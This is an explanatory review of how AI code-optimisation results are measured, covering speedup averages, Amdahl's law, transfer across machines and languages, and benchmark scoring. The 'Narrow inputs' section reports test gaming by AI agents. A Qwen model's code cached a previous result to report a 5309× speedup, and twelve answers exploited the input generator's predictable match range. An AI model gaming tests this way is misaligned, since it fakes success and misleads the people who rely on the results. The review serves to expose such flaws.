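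The tests covered only static control parts, so they included all 30 PolyBench programs, 84 TSVC loops and 49 LORE loops. The table gives average speedups over the original code, with GCC as the compiler.

| Method | PolyBench | TSVC | LORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOOPRAG with DeepSeek | 23.97× | 32.66× | 20.44× |
| LOOPRAG with GPT-4 | 14.58× | 31.35× | 14.86× |
| DeepSeek alone | 1.61× | 6.75× | 1.72× |
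| GPT-4 alone | 1.61× | 4.91× | 1.60× |
| Pluto | 43.29× | 5.88× | 4.03× |

LOOPRAG has its highest speedups on TSVC, but also its smallest average advantage over the plain models. That advantage is 5.61× on TSVC, against 11.97× on PolyBench and 11.59× on LORE, though the LORE figure seems to be a slip, since the table implies about 10.59×. Zhi and colleagues explain that TSVC loops are easier for a plain model to improve, which leaves less for LOOPRAG to add.

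They also say that a few extreme results distort the TSVC average. Loop s233 reached 412× with DeepSeek, and s319 reached 308× with GPT-4, thanks to better use of the cache and a machine with 48 processor cores. The average is an arithmetic mean over 84 loops, so s233 alone contributes about 4.9 to the 32.66×. In a geometric mean, s233 would raise the result by only about 7% compared with a loop that gained nothing. Zhi and colleagues excluded speedups above 600×, but both loops fall below that limit.

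A geometric mean wouldn't have worked with their other rule, which counts a failed rewrite as 0×, because a single zero makes the whole mean zero. Counting failures as 1× instead would reduce LOOPRAG's advantage over plain models on PolyBench from 11.97× to about 10.1×, because the change helps the plain models proportionally more.

The choice of benchmark suite even determines whether LOOPRAG, which uses a language model, outperforms Pluto, an older tool. On average, LOOPRAG's speedup is 0.45 times Pluto's on PolyBench, 5.44 times on TSVC and 4.38 times on LORE. Pluto specialises in the kind of code that makes up PolyBench. On the other two suites, it may apply changes that don't make the code faster, such as dividing a short loop into blocks.

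LOOPRAG's average speedup on TSVC was only 0.72 times that of Polly, a polyhedral optimiser for Clang, yet LOOPRAG produced the faster code for more than half of the loops. The average can still favour Polly because it depends on the size of each speedup, not just on which optimiser produced the faster code.

Some weaknesses show up in only one benchmark suite. LOOPRAG slowed PolyBench's `jacobi-2d`, which repeatedly updates each point in a grid from its neighbours, to 0.58×. This pattern is common in image processing but, according to Zhi and colleagues, rare in TSVC and LORE. LOOPRAG split the work into blocks but missed a further change that would have let the processor cores work in parallel.

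### ComPilot on one suite and five input sizes

*Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (Merouani, Kara Bernou and Baghdadi, 2025) tested a system called ComPilot on PolyBench alone. Its language model proposes changes from a fixed list, such as swapping two loops or running one in parallel, rather than writing code. A compiler checks each proposal, applies it if it is legal and reports the new running time. This avoids incorrect rewrites, although about two-thirds of the proposals were invalid or illegal.

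The main reported speedup is a geometric mean of 3.54× over the original code, using the best of five runs for each of 150 cases (30 programs at five input sizes). A single run gives 2.66×, with a 95% interval of 2.60× to 2.77×. This interval reflects how much the model's answers vary from run to run, but not how the result might change with other programs.

Even 2.66× is far above the typical speedup. In a single run, the median speedup was 1.24×, while the top tenth of cases exceeded 23.65× and one reached 339×. Several programs, including the equation solver `ludcmp`, gained almost nothing at any size. A geometric mean reduces the influence of extreme values but doesn't remove it. *Compiler-Grounded Hierarchical Diagnosis for LLM-Based Triton Kernel Optimization* (2026) shows a similar gap for 37 GPU kernels, with a geometric mean of 4.35× and a median of 2.73×. The gap is smaller for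 the 209 problems in *CompoundingKernel*, which have a mean of 4.40× and a median of 3.78×.

Merouani and colleagues also report that ComPilot's code, again the best of five runs, was 2.94 times as fast as Pluto's, but this result depends on input size. The speedup over Pluto was 16.35× on the smallest inputs, 5.19× on the next size up and 1.06× on the second largest. On the largest inputs, ComPilot's code was slower than Pluto's, at 0.82×. The geometric mean for the two largest sizes is about 0.93×. Pluto applies the same rules whatever the size, and these can slow down small programs. When the researchers assumed that a user would discard Pluto's changes whenever they made a program slower, ComPilot's overall advantage fell to 1.78×.

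Input size may also help explain why ComPilot beats Pluto on PolyBench while LOOPRAG loses to Pluto. Zhi and colleagues tested LOOPRAG only at PolyBench's largest input size, where ComPilot also loses. The two studies also used different models, machines and kinds of average, so input size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

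## Does a faster kernel mean a faster program?

VecTrans, LOOPRAG and ComPilot speed up loops and small programs that run on their own. In a larger program, a loop takes up only part of the running time, so making it faster speeds up the whole program by less. How much less depends on the loop's share of the running time, which a benchmark of isolated kernels can't measure.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a program takes time T and spends a fraction p of it in one kernel. An optimiser then makes the kernel s times as fast. The kernel now takes pT/s, while the rest of the program still takes (1 − p)T. The speedup of the whole program is therefore

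$$S = \frac{T}{(1-p)T + pT/s} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

How much a faster kernel speeds up a program depends on how much of the program's running time is spent in that kernel. This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument in 1967. If a program takes 100 seconds and spends 20 of them in a kernel that becomes 5 times as fast, the kernel's time falls to 4 seconds and the total to 84, making the program about 1.19 times as fast. If the kernel instead sped up by 1.77×, the average for VecTrans, the program would be about 1.10 times as fast.

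| Kernel's share of running time | Program speedup if the kernel is 2× faster | If it is 5× faster | If it takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03× | 1.04× | 1.05× |
| 20% | 1.11× | 1.19× | 1.25× |
| 80% | 1.67× | 2.78× | 5× |

Doubling the speed of a kernel that takes 80% of a program's runtime speeds up the program more than any possible improvement to a kernel that takes 20%. Repeated improvements to the same kernel also speed up the program less each time. In the 100-second example, the improved kernel takes only 4 of the remaining 84 seconds, so making it another 5 times as fast would speed up the program by just 1.04×.

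The formula assumes that the rest of the program takes as long as before and doesn't run at the same time as the kernel. If the program computes while it waits for a disk, for example, a faster kernel may only leave it idle for longer until the disk finishes. The share p can also change with the input, so one program can have several values of S.

The law can also be used to find the kernel's original share of the program's running time if a developer reports the percentage of time saved in both the kernel and the whole program. That share is the program's percentage divided by the kernel's.

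### A 23% faster kernel and 1% less training time

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which Gemini language models write and revise programs while automated tests score the results. One of the system's tasks was to speed up a kernel that multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel splits each multiplication into blocks, and the system found a better rule for choosing their size. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

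The kernel therefore took roughly 5% of the training time. The share was about 4.3% if "23% faster" means that the kernel's running time fell by 23%, and about 5.3% if it means that its speed rose by 23%, which cuts running time by about 19%. Rounding widens the range to about 2% to 8%, because any true saving between 0.5% and 1.5% would round to 1%.

The 23% figure is good evidence of how much faster the kernel became, because DeepMind's engineers collected matrix sizes from the kernel's users, let AlphaEvolve tune the rule on half of them, and kept the other half for testing. But repeating the 23% without the 1% cut in training time suggests that Gemini now trains almost a quarter faster. Google DeepMind put both numbers in the same sentence, which prevents that misreading. For another kernel, which computes the attention step in a language model, the announcement gives a speedup of up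 to 32.5% but no figure for the whole model.

A saving of 1% can still be worth a lot. On a training run that occupies 10,000 chips for 100 days, it frees all of them for a day. Google DeepMind also reports that a new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. Someone with a single server might spend more on finding an improvement that small than it saved. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, found these gains impressive but noted that Google had published too little for him to evaluate them in depth.

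Some later gains are much larger. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update on the system's uses, reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and that Schrödinger, a chemistry software company, sped up both the training and the use of its molecular simulation models by about 4×. By Amdahl's law, the changes must have affected code that took at least half the running time at Klarna and at least three quarters at Schrödinger. The update doesn't describe the baselines, though, and code that nobody had tuned carefully would leave more room for improvement than Google's own training kernels.

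### Short lists and long lists

The gap between two accurate figures was even wider for AlphaDev, an earlier DeepMind system. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaDev to build sorting routines one processor instruction at a time, as moves in a game. It scored points for correctness and speed. LLVM's standard C++ library adopted its routines for lists of three, four and five elements.

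These tiny routines matter because a program that sorts a long list usually divides it into ever smaller pieces, then calls a short sort on each one. The announcement *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023) reported that the library became up to 70% faster for short sequences and about 1.7% faster for sequences of more than 250,000 elements. Most of the work in a long sort happens before the pieces are that short. If the short sorts inside a long one had gained the full 70%, they would have taken only about 2–4% of the long sort's original time. Their share was probably somewhat higher, because 70% was the largest gain.

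Someone who hears only "70% faster sorting" will probably think of long lists, where slow sorting is noticeable. The short-list figure is still relevant in practice, because programs run such routines trillions of times a day. Even a 1.7% saving adds up across all the users of a standard library, who only have to update it.

The 70% also depends on the baseline. AlphaDev's routine for three elements has 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the best human version. For five elements it has 42 instead of 46, and for four elements there is no difference. Savings that small are unlikely to make code 70% faster, so much of the gain probably came from replacing library code that was slower than the best human routines. The published timings allow a direct comparison with the best human versions for routines that handle any length up to a limit, and there AlphaDev's code is only about 4–6% faster.

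AlphaDev's short sorting routines look far more useful on long lists when the baseline is weaker. In *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance*, Aly, Jensen and ElAarag (2025) built them into quick sort, a textbook method. Their version was 1.5 times as fast as classical quick sort on already sorted lists of up to a million elements. Classical quick sort normally has no special routine for short pieces, whereas the C++ library already had one and so had much less to gain.

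### Written cases and real projects

AlphaEvolve and AlphaDev worked on code that engineers already knew to be important. Other studies test whether language models can find improvements in realistic programs, including improvements that a compiler misses because it lacks information. For example, a loop may be safe to vectorise only if two arrays never overlap in memory, and the evidence for that may be in the code that calls the function containing the loop.

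*Can Large Language Models Recover Semantic Optimization Opportunities That Compilers Miss?* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SeGaBench, a benchmark of such cases. It has 100 synthetic cases that the researchers wrote and 20 real-world cases based on time-consuming code from six scientific computing projects. Every case has a hidden reference solution that runs at least 1.05 times as fast as the best compiled version of the original.

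Five models answered each case five times without feedback from a compiler or tests, giving 3,000 responses in total. To succeed, a response had to identify the missing fact, turn it into correct code and reach a speedup of at least 1.05×. The reported success rate was 86.6% on the synthetic cases and 67.0% on the real-world ones.

These two rates are for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the five models, although the paper doesn't name the model when it reports them. They correspond to 433 of 500 responses and 67 of 100, which combine to give the model's overall rate of 83.3%. No other model fits, because the next best, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, had an overall rate of 63.8%, below both figures. The five models together succeeded in only about 40% of responses.

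The other two stronger models, DeepSeek-V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, also did worse on the real-world cases than on the synthetic ones. The two weaker models, Llama 3.3 70B and Ternary Bonsai 27B, succeeded in only 5–6% of responses overall, but they did better on the real-world cases because they offered a solution more often.

Twenty cases are too few to establish how large the fall is. If the five answers to each case were independent, a textbook 95% interval around 67.0% would run from about 58% to 76%. If they always succeeded or failed together, there would in effect be only 20 results, and the interval would run from about 46% to 88%, which includes the synthetic rate. The correct interval is somewhere in between. GPT-5.6 Sol failed all five attempts on 8 of the 120 cases, which would almost never happen if the answers were independent. Both intervals also assume that the cases were drawn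 at random, but Jiang and colleagues chose them partly because they were reproducible and had a measurable speedup to find.

The size of the speedups fell more consistently, dropping for every model. Among correct answers, the median speedup ranged from 1.95× to 7.29× across the five models on synthetic cases, but only from 1.04× to 1.29× on real-world cases. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a gap between isolated opportunities and the performance of whole applications. Amdahl's law would explain such a gap if the real-world cases contain more code that the change doesn't affect. Experienced programmers may also have left less to improve in established scientific software, and the medians aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations. All the timings come from one Mac mini with one compiler.

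### Finding the slow code first

An optimiser can avoid much of this loss by measuring where a program spends its time before changing anything. *SysLLMatic* (Peng, Gupte and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this with a profiler, which records how long each part of a program takes. A language model then rewrites the slowest parts using a catalogue of 43 optimisation patterns. The system measures the program again after each change, because removing one bottleneck often exposes another. According to Peng and colleagues, repository-level optimisation benchmarks such as SWE-Perf skip this search by assuming that somebody has already identified the code to improve.

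SysLLMatic's evaluation covered two sets of small programs and five large Java applications from the DaCapo suite. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, SysLLMatic improved up to 8.9% more programs than a rival language-model method, with gains of similar size. Ordinary compiler optimisation also did well there. On SciMark2, a set of scientific kernels in Java, SysLLMatic had the largest gains and improved the most programs.

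On the DaCapo applications, SysLLMatic reduced latency, the time taken to complete the work, by an average factor of 1.54. Compiler optimisation reduced it by a factor of only 1.01, despite its strong results on HumanEval. SysLLMatic also cut energy use by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.08 for the compiler. The 8.9% is a share of programs and the 1.54× is a speedup, so comparing them can't show whether the system did better on small programs or large ones. The DaCapo results do show that it could improve whole applications. In a survey cited by Peng and colleagues, only 5 of 55 studies of language-model optimisation tested complete real projects.

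Much of the average speedup comes from one application, BioJava. SysLLMatic made this program for analysing biological data 3.62 times as fast by spreading its work over several processor cores. The other four applications averaged only about 1.02× if the 1.54× is an arithmetic mean, or about 1.24× if it is a geometric mean.

BioJava also shows that a program can speed up a lot when one part takes most of its running time. Amdahl's law implies that the changes affected code that took at least 72% of the original time. The energy saving was smaller than the speedup, at 2.15×, because several cores working at once draw more power than one.

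### Tuning on whole programs

Some optimisations affect code throughout a program, so the natural way to test them is to build and measure the whole program. One example is inlining, in which a compiler replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. This avoids the overhead of the call and can reveal further simplifications, but too many copies make the program larger. Compilers use heuristics that experts have refined over decades to decide when to inline.

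In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to search for better heuristics in the LLVM compiler. A language model writes a rule in C++, and a separate program adjusts its numerical settings. Magellan then rebuilds the compiler with the new rule, compiles a large application and scores the result. The table shows which programs the researchers tuned each rule on and where they tested it.

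| Goal of the rule | Tuned on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller programs, through inlining | One internal Google search application | The same application | 5.23% smaller |
| | | Versions of it from four consecutive months | 5.75–5.95% smaller |
| | | More than ten other Google programs | 8.79% smaller on average |
| Faster programs, through inlining | Clang | Clang | 0.61% faster |
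| Better use of the processor's registers | A large search workload | The same workload | 0.15% worse |

The size reduction carried over to later versions of the search application and to programs from other areas, including software for embedded devices, without further tuning of the rule. The rule slightly outperformed a neural network that Google already used for the same decisions, whose average reduction was 8.52%. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to general features of code. For instance, inlining a function that is called only once removes both the call and the separate copy of the function. That explanation is a reason to expect similar savings elsewhere, although all the tested programs came from one company.

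Chen and colleagues didn't test the speed rule on other programs, so there is no comparable evidence that the 0.61% gain carries over. The gain was also hard to find. A search with Gemini 2.5 Pro stalled at 2.4% slower than LLVM's own rule, and a search from scratch with the stronger Gemini 3 Pro failed to beat it. The improvement came when Gemini 3 Pro started from the older model's best rule.

The 0.61% gain applies to all of Clang's running time, so it should be compared with the roughly 1% of Gemini's training time that AlphaEvolve saved by speeding up a kernel by 23%. Chen and colleagues chose a whole program because small benchmarks are often poor proxies for large production software, where the running time is spread over so many functions that speeding up any single kernel makes little difference.

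The size result is probably also the source of the claim in Google DeepMind's 2026 update that AlphaEvolve provided insights for compiler strategies that reduced the "storage footprint of software by nearly 9%". Without the table, a reader can't tell that this figure covers a little over ten Google programs, or that the rule was designed to make programs smaller, not faster.

### Weighting GPU kernels by the time they take

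Kernel benchmark averages usually count every kernel equally, even if one takes far more time in practice than the others. In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this with Atrex-Bench, a benchmark built from records of language models and similar systems running in Alibaba's data centres. It contains 30 operations in 440 variants, which differ mainly in input size, and weights each operation according to its share of GPU time.

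The five heaviest operations account for about 64% of the weight, including 36.1% for one form of attention. A simple normalisation step accounts for 2.5%, but it has 56 variants, while attention has 25. A plain average over all variants would therefore count normalisation more than twice as heavily as attention, even though attention takes about 14 times as much GPU time.

Atrex-Bench also compares each kernel with a limit set by the hardware. If a kernel has to perform F arithmetic operations and move M bytes of data, on a chip that can perform at most P operations and move at most B bytes per second, it can't finish in less than

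$$T_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{F}{P}, \frac{M}{B}\right)$$

The kernel's score is this minimum time divided by its actual time. The table gives results for three of the six models that Yang and colleagues tested. The two speed columns are medians over the operations each model solved. The last column is the weighted average score, counting any operation the model failed completely as zero.

| Model | Correct variants | Speed relative to a standard compiler | Speed relative to the kernel in use | Weighted share of the hardware limit |
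|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 3.06× | 0.85× | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.0% | 2.29× | 0.99× | 5.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 84.8% | 1.10× | 0.19× | 4.7% |

GPT-5.5's kernels were about 3× faster than those from the standard compiler, `torch.compile`. For a typical operation, though, they were slower than Alibaba's existing kernels, which its engineers had already optimized well beyond what the compiler produces. A benchmark that compared GPT-5.5's kernels only with the compiler's would therefore not show whether they were an improvement for Alibaba.

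Of the two leading models, Opus 4.7 came closer to the existing kernels on the typical operation, but GPT-5.5's weighted score was almost twice as high. Opus did well on operations limited by data movement, with a median of 20.7% of the hardware limit. On operations limited by arithmetic, which include the heaviest ones, its median was 0.9%, against 7.4% for GPT-5.5.

The kernels Alibaba already uses are also far from the limit, so the 10.7% does not mean that its systems could run nearly ten times as fast. GPT-5.5's unweighted median score was 12.9%, at 0.85 times the speed of the existing kernels, which suggests that those kernels reach about 15% of the limit on a typical operation. The same calculation for Opus gives about 11%. Both estimates are rough, because dividing one median by another does not give the exact median for the existing kernels.

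A correct answer didn't always contain a new kernel either. Yang and colleagues asked for code in FlyDSL, a language the models had hardly seen in training, but many answers called existing PyTorch or vendor functions instead. For Qwen3.7-Max, FlyDSL code accounted for an average of only 43.8% of the running time. This matters when measuring how well a model writes kernels, though a user who only wants fast code may not mind. The unfamiliar language may also have lowered the scores, so they are weak evidence of how well models write kernels in more common languages.

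Better tools improved the results. Yang and colleagues built an agent that measures its kernels repeatedly and consults a library of optimisation advice. In a small case study, its kernels beat the existing ones on both attention operations. The models have also improved since. *Omokage* (2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon, on 30 scientific computing kernels and scored each result against a performance bound for that kernel. Neon's geometric mean was 198% of the bound over the kernels it got right, but a few cases where it switched to a faster algorithm raised that average, including one that reached 201×. On the 24 kernels where no model changed the algorithm, Opus 5.5 led with 161%, and Neon had 136%. These kernels and bounds differ from Alibaba's, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the 10.7% is probably out of date.

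Even the weighted score covers only time on the GPU. Doubling the speed of the heaviest attention operation would save about 18% of the GPU time that the 30 operations take. If those 30 operations made up half of a user's wait for an answer, with the network and other processing taking the rest, the wait would shrink by about 9%.

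## Does a result on one kind of program hold for other kinds, languages and machines?

Code that an AI system has made faster usually stays faster on a different machine, if it runs there. Rankings of the AI systems are less stable and can change with the kind of program, the programming language or the scoring rule. Much of the evidence comes from HPCAgent-Bench, a benchmark by Budanaz and colleagues that applies the same tests to three kinds of code.

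### Three kinds of code under the same tests

HPCAgent-Bench has 722 kernels in three tracks: 262 loops, 150 of them from TSVC; 179 scientific kernels, some from weather and molecular simulation codes; and 281 machine-learning kernels, ranging from single operations to whole networks. An agent (a language model that can run tools and revise its work) receives a slow version of each kernel and tries to write a faster one. The experiments used Qwen3.8-27B, Kimi-K2.7 and OSS-120B, three open-weight models that anyone can download.

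The agent never sees the inputs used to grade it. While it works, it can usually send drafts to a scoring tool, which tests them on hidden inputs and returns only the speedup. The final grade uses new inputs of varying sizes and values, generated from a separate secret seed, and an answer must be correct on all of them.

The speedup on each input is the ratio of the baseline's median running time to the answer's. If a statistical test doesn't confirm that the running times differ, the speedup counts as 1×. A kernel's score is the geometric mean over its inputs, and the benchmark score is the geometric mean over the solved kernels.

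To test a change, such as giving the agent a profiler, Budanaz and colleagues compare speedups only on the kernels that the agent solved both with and without the change. In their made-up example, a change raises the number of solved kernels from seven to eight. On the seven shared kernels, the mean speedup rises from 2.44× to 2.97×, a ratio of 1.22. The extra kernel has a speedup of 2×, so dividing the mean over all eight kernels by the mean over the original seven would give 1.16 and make the change look less useful. The paired ratio has a 95% interval of 0.71 to 2.00, so seven kernels are too few to establish that the change helped.

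### Narrow inputs

The choice of inputs can affect a measured speedup as much as the choice of kernels. TSVC's loop s311 adds up the elements of an array. When Budanaz and colleagues relaxed their rules and timed this loop on fixed inputs, code from Qwen3.8-27B achieved a 5309× speedup. The code had stored the total from an earlier run and returned it whenever the array's address and a few sampled elements matched. On new inputs, its speedup was 20×.

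Another kernel finds the first element of an array that exceeds a threshold. The agents could read the program that generated its test inputs, which always placed the only match between 40% and 70% of the way through the array. Twelve final answers searched that range first, so they were correct on every input the generator could produce but wrong on any array with an earlier match. The judge rejected them once the hidden inputs included such arrays.

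A loop's task class can depend on its inputs. One kernel computes each element of an array from the element K places earlier, where K is known only when the program runs. If K is 0, the iterations are independent. If K is 1, they form a single chain like the running total, and if K is large, they form many separate chains that can run in parallel. The benchmark times the kernel at several values of K because a single value would cover only one of these cases. Kimi-K2.7's answer runs the chains in parallel and also splits up the work inside each chain, for a speedup of 34.6×.

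### Do models find the same kernels hard?

Budanaz and colleagues ranked the kernels in each track by how much each model sped them up, then compared the rankings of different models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlations were 0.77–0.96 for loops, 0.58–0.71 for scientific kernels and 0.10–0.71 for machine learning.

These figures compare models within a track, not one model's results across tracks, so they only indirectly support the researchers' warning that "a finding on one track need not hold on another". They do show that one model's results on loops are a good guide to which loops another model will speed up. The same may not be true of machine learning, but the evidence is thin. The comparison of Qwen3.8-27B with OSS-120B on that track covers only nine tasks, so the correlation of 0.71 has a rough 95% interval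 of 0.1 to 0.9. The baseline there is also PyTorch code that already runs in parallel. If this leaves most tasks with similar speedups, small differences can change their order.

The gaps between models support the warning more directly. Qwen3.8-27B's code was 1.26 times as fast as OSS-120B's on loops written in C and 7.3 times as fast on machine-learning tasks, but those tasks ran on a GPU and the C loops on an ordinary processor. The same loops were also tested in HIP, AMD's language for GPU code, which helps separate the effect of the hardware from that of the task. In HIP, Qwen's code was about 3.3 times as fast as OSS's, a ratio 2.58 times as large as in C. On a logarithmic scale, the move to a GPU could thus account for about half of the increase from 1.26 to 7.3, and the change of task for the rest.

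Some results held across tracks. Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi-K2.7 performed similarly both on loops in C and on machine-learning tasks with one GPU. Feedback from the scoring tool also helped on both loops and scientific kernels. Without it, the agents' code ran 0.86 times as fast on loops and 0.81 times as fast on scientific kernels.

The study tested no proprietary models, used at most 40 kernels per comparison, and ran each set-up once per kernel. A single run can be far from typical. In 20 identical attempts at a text-search kernel, Qwen3.8-27B's speedup ranged from 0.51× to 99.5×. With this much variation, a comparison on 40 kernels can reliably detect a difference in speed only if it is at least about 1.3× to 2×.

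### The same code on a second machine

The original tests ran on an AMD chip that combines 24 processor cores with a GPU. Budanaz and colleagues then regraded the final answers for the loop track on an Nvidia system with 72 Arm cores and a different GPU. They skipped answers that used features specific to the first machine. Triton, which appears in the table, is another language for GPU kernels.

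| Language | Skipped as device-specific | Share of the rest still correct | Rank correlation of speedups | Change in mean speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 29% | 99% | 0.96 | 1.61× |
| Fortran | 0% | 93% | 0.92 | 1.40× |
| HIP | 25% | 95% | 0.84 | 1.16× |
| Triton | 4% | 98% | 0.95 | 1.09× |

Of the answers without device-specific code, 93–99% remained correct on the new machine, and the loops that gained most on one machine tended to gain most on the other. This is good evidence of transfer between machines, though the size of the speedup carried over less exactly. The C answers gained 1.61 times as much on the new machine because they used its 72 cores better than the baseline did.

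The skipped answers matter to anyone who distributes software. If they count as failures, about 70% of the C answers and 71% of the HIP answers carried over to another machine. Someone who uses only one kind of machine may not mind this, and nobody had asked the agents for code that works on others. The test also covered only loops, so it gives no direct evidence about the scientific or machine-learning kernels.

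Writing new code for an unfamiliar machine is a different problem from moving finished code to one. *CodegenBench* (2026) tested nine models on three kinds of processor: x86, the standard type in servers and many PCs; Huawei's Kunpeng; and Sunway, a Chinese supercomputer design. The models did worst on Sunway, which has the least public documentation and example code. A model's skill on x86 is therefore weak evidence that it can optimise code for a poorly documented machine.

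### Programming languages

*PerfCodeBench* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,854 optimisation tasks in six languages. Each task has a slow baseline and a faster reference version. The efficiency score is the share of the gap between them that a model's code closes. The score is 0% if the code is wrong or no faster than the baseline, and 100% if the code matches or beats the reference. The table averages the results of six strong models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

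| Language | Share of tasks | Correct answers | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 58.63% | 74.73% | 69.20% |
| Java | 9.49% | 77.27% | 71.36% |
| C | 8.74% | 45.16% | 31.33% |
| Go | 8.63% | 76.67% | 71.14% |
| Python | 7.77% | 85.53% | 71.87% |
| CUDA | 6.74% | 10.53% | 6.97% |

Results were similar in C++, Java, Go and Python, much lower in C, and close to zero in CUDA, Nvidia's language for GPU code. The overall score doesn't show this because it depends mostly on C++. GPT-5.4 had the highest overall rate of correct answers among 20 models, at 71.25%, but solved only 3 of the 125 CUDA tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 23 of them despite an overall rate of 54.48%, so it would have been the better choice of the two for GPU work.

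The table doesn't isolate the effect of language, because the tasks also differ between languages. The CUDA result may also partly reflect how the test was run. Jing and colleagues allowed one attempt with no compiler feedback, and in one of their CUDA examples, even the reference version exceeded the time limit. GPU code was much less of an obstacle in HPCAgent-Bench, where Qwen3.8-27B solved 39 of 40 loops in HIP. The model had tools and feedback there, but the loops were probably also simpler.

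Comparing models only on solutions to the same problem in the same language avoids part of this difficulty. *PerfArena* (2026) does this for newer models in seven languages. Across its two problem sets, GPT-6 Astra was the only model that no other significantly beat on speed, energy use or peak memory. On one of the sets, however, it produced the fastest code in only five of the languages, and Claude Opus 5.5 produced the fastest in Python and PHP.

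### Types of computation

*HPC-Bench* sorts its programs by type of computation. Three models from 2025 tried to speed up 92 programs, first on one processor core and then with OpenMP, a standard way to divide loops among several cores. The table gives the expected best speedup from three attempts, averaged over the models and the programs of each type. A program's speedup counts as zero if no attempt is both correct and at least as fast as the original.

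| Type of computation | Programs | One core | 16 threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces between particles | 6 | 2.56× | 7.17× |
| Dense matrices | 22 | 1.35× | 2.30× |
| Fluid flow | 2 | 0.05× | 1.65× |
| Sparse matrices (mostly zeros) | 3 | 0.65× | near 0× |

The gains vary widely, but some of these types contain very few programs. There are only two fluid-flow programs, and no model produced a correct parallel version of one of them. The fluid-flow average with 16 threads therefore depends on the other program, which must have averaged about 3.3×. Most of the values behind the 0.05× average on one core are zeros, so it doesn't mean that the code ran 20 times slower.

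Input size may also explain part of the pattern. One of the sparse-matrix programs runs in about 3.8 microseconds. Starting several threads can take longer than that, so even a perfect division of the work could make the program slower. Larger sparse matrices might have given a better result. Short running times also help explain why, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the median of the best speedups with 16 threads was only 0.05×. The mean was 2.43× because a few programs sped up far more, including a matrix multiplication that reached almost 50×.

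The effect of asking for parallel code is easier to isolate, because the single-core and OpenMP tests used the same 92 programs. The share of correct answers fell from 76.9% on one core to 61.4% with OpenMP. It was 38.8% for CUDA, but that test used a different set of 22 programs, so the choice of tasks may account for some of the further drop.

### Reference solutions that don't hold up

In other benchmarks, an agent has to speed up a real software project, a format adapted from SWE-bench's bug-fixing tasks. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) audited three of these benchmarks, GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* Each task comes with a reference patch, a change to the code meant to speed it up. They ran every reference patch three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine and checked whether it still met the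 benchmark's original rule for including the task.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster than the original code in all 12 runs | Met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 runs | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.20% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.04% |

A typical SWE-Perf task's result varied by 1.41 percentage points between runs, less than in the other two benchmarks. But the typical reference patch saved almost no time, so even small fluctuations could hide the gain. Chen and colleagues suggest that the savings were so small because SWE-Perf times a project's ordinary unit tests, which may barely use the improved code. The other two benchmarks use workloads designed to measure performance.

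Most of the GSO failures are less serious. The benchmark's rule generally requires a speedup of at least 1.2× on every selected test, and 91 of the 102 patches were faster than the original code every time. Requiring success in all 12 runs is also strict, because a patch with an independent 95% chance of passing each run would pass all 12 only 54% of the time.

### Tasks, scoring and noise in a ranking

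Eight AI systems appeared in the public rankings of both GSO and SWE-fficiency, which makes 28 pairs. The two benchmarks disagreed about which system was better in 9 of them. Different tasks could explain this, but so could the scoring rules. GSO counts the share of tasks on which a system's patch is correct and at least as fast as the reference. SWE-fficiency divides the system's speedup on each task by the reference's speedup, giving a ratio r, and takes a harmonic mean over N tasks:

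$$\text{score} = \frac{N}{\sum_i 1/\max(r_i,\ 0.001)}$$

A task on which the system matches the reference adds 1 to the sum, while a task at the minimum ratio adds 1,000. If a system matched the reference on 497 of the 498 tasks and fell to the minimum on the other, its score would drop from 1 to 0.33. For each of the eight systems, the worst ten tasks made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in the score. This penalty can suit a user for whom one severe slowdown would be a disaster, but it makes the score a poor summary of typical performance.

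Chen and colleagues rescored the published results in several ways, which helps to separate the effect of the tasks from that of the scoring.

| Rankings compared | What differs | Pairs in a different order, of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| GSO and SWE-fficiency, official scores | Tasks and scoring | 9 |
| Both with GSO's rule | Tasks | 6 |
| Both with SWE-fficiency's rule | Tasks | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency with minimum ratios of 0.001 and 0.5 | Scoring | 8 |

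Scoring alone can reorder the systems, since 8 pairs changed places when the researchers limited how much one bad task could count. The tasks appear to matter too, because the two benchmarks still disagree when both use the same scoring rule. But the effect of the tasks depends on the rule, so we can't subtract 6 from 9 and attribute the other 3 disagreements to scoring. With SWE-fficiency's rule, a few very bad results dominate each ranking, and the benchmarks disagree on 11 pairs, compared with about 14 for two unrelated rankings.

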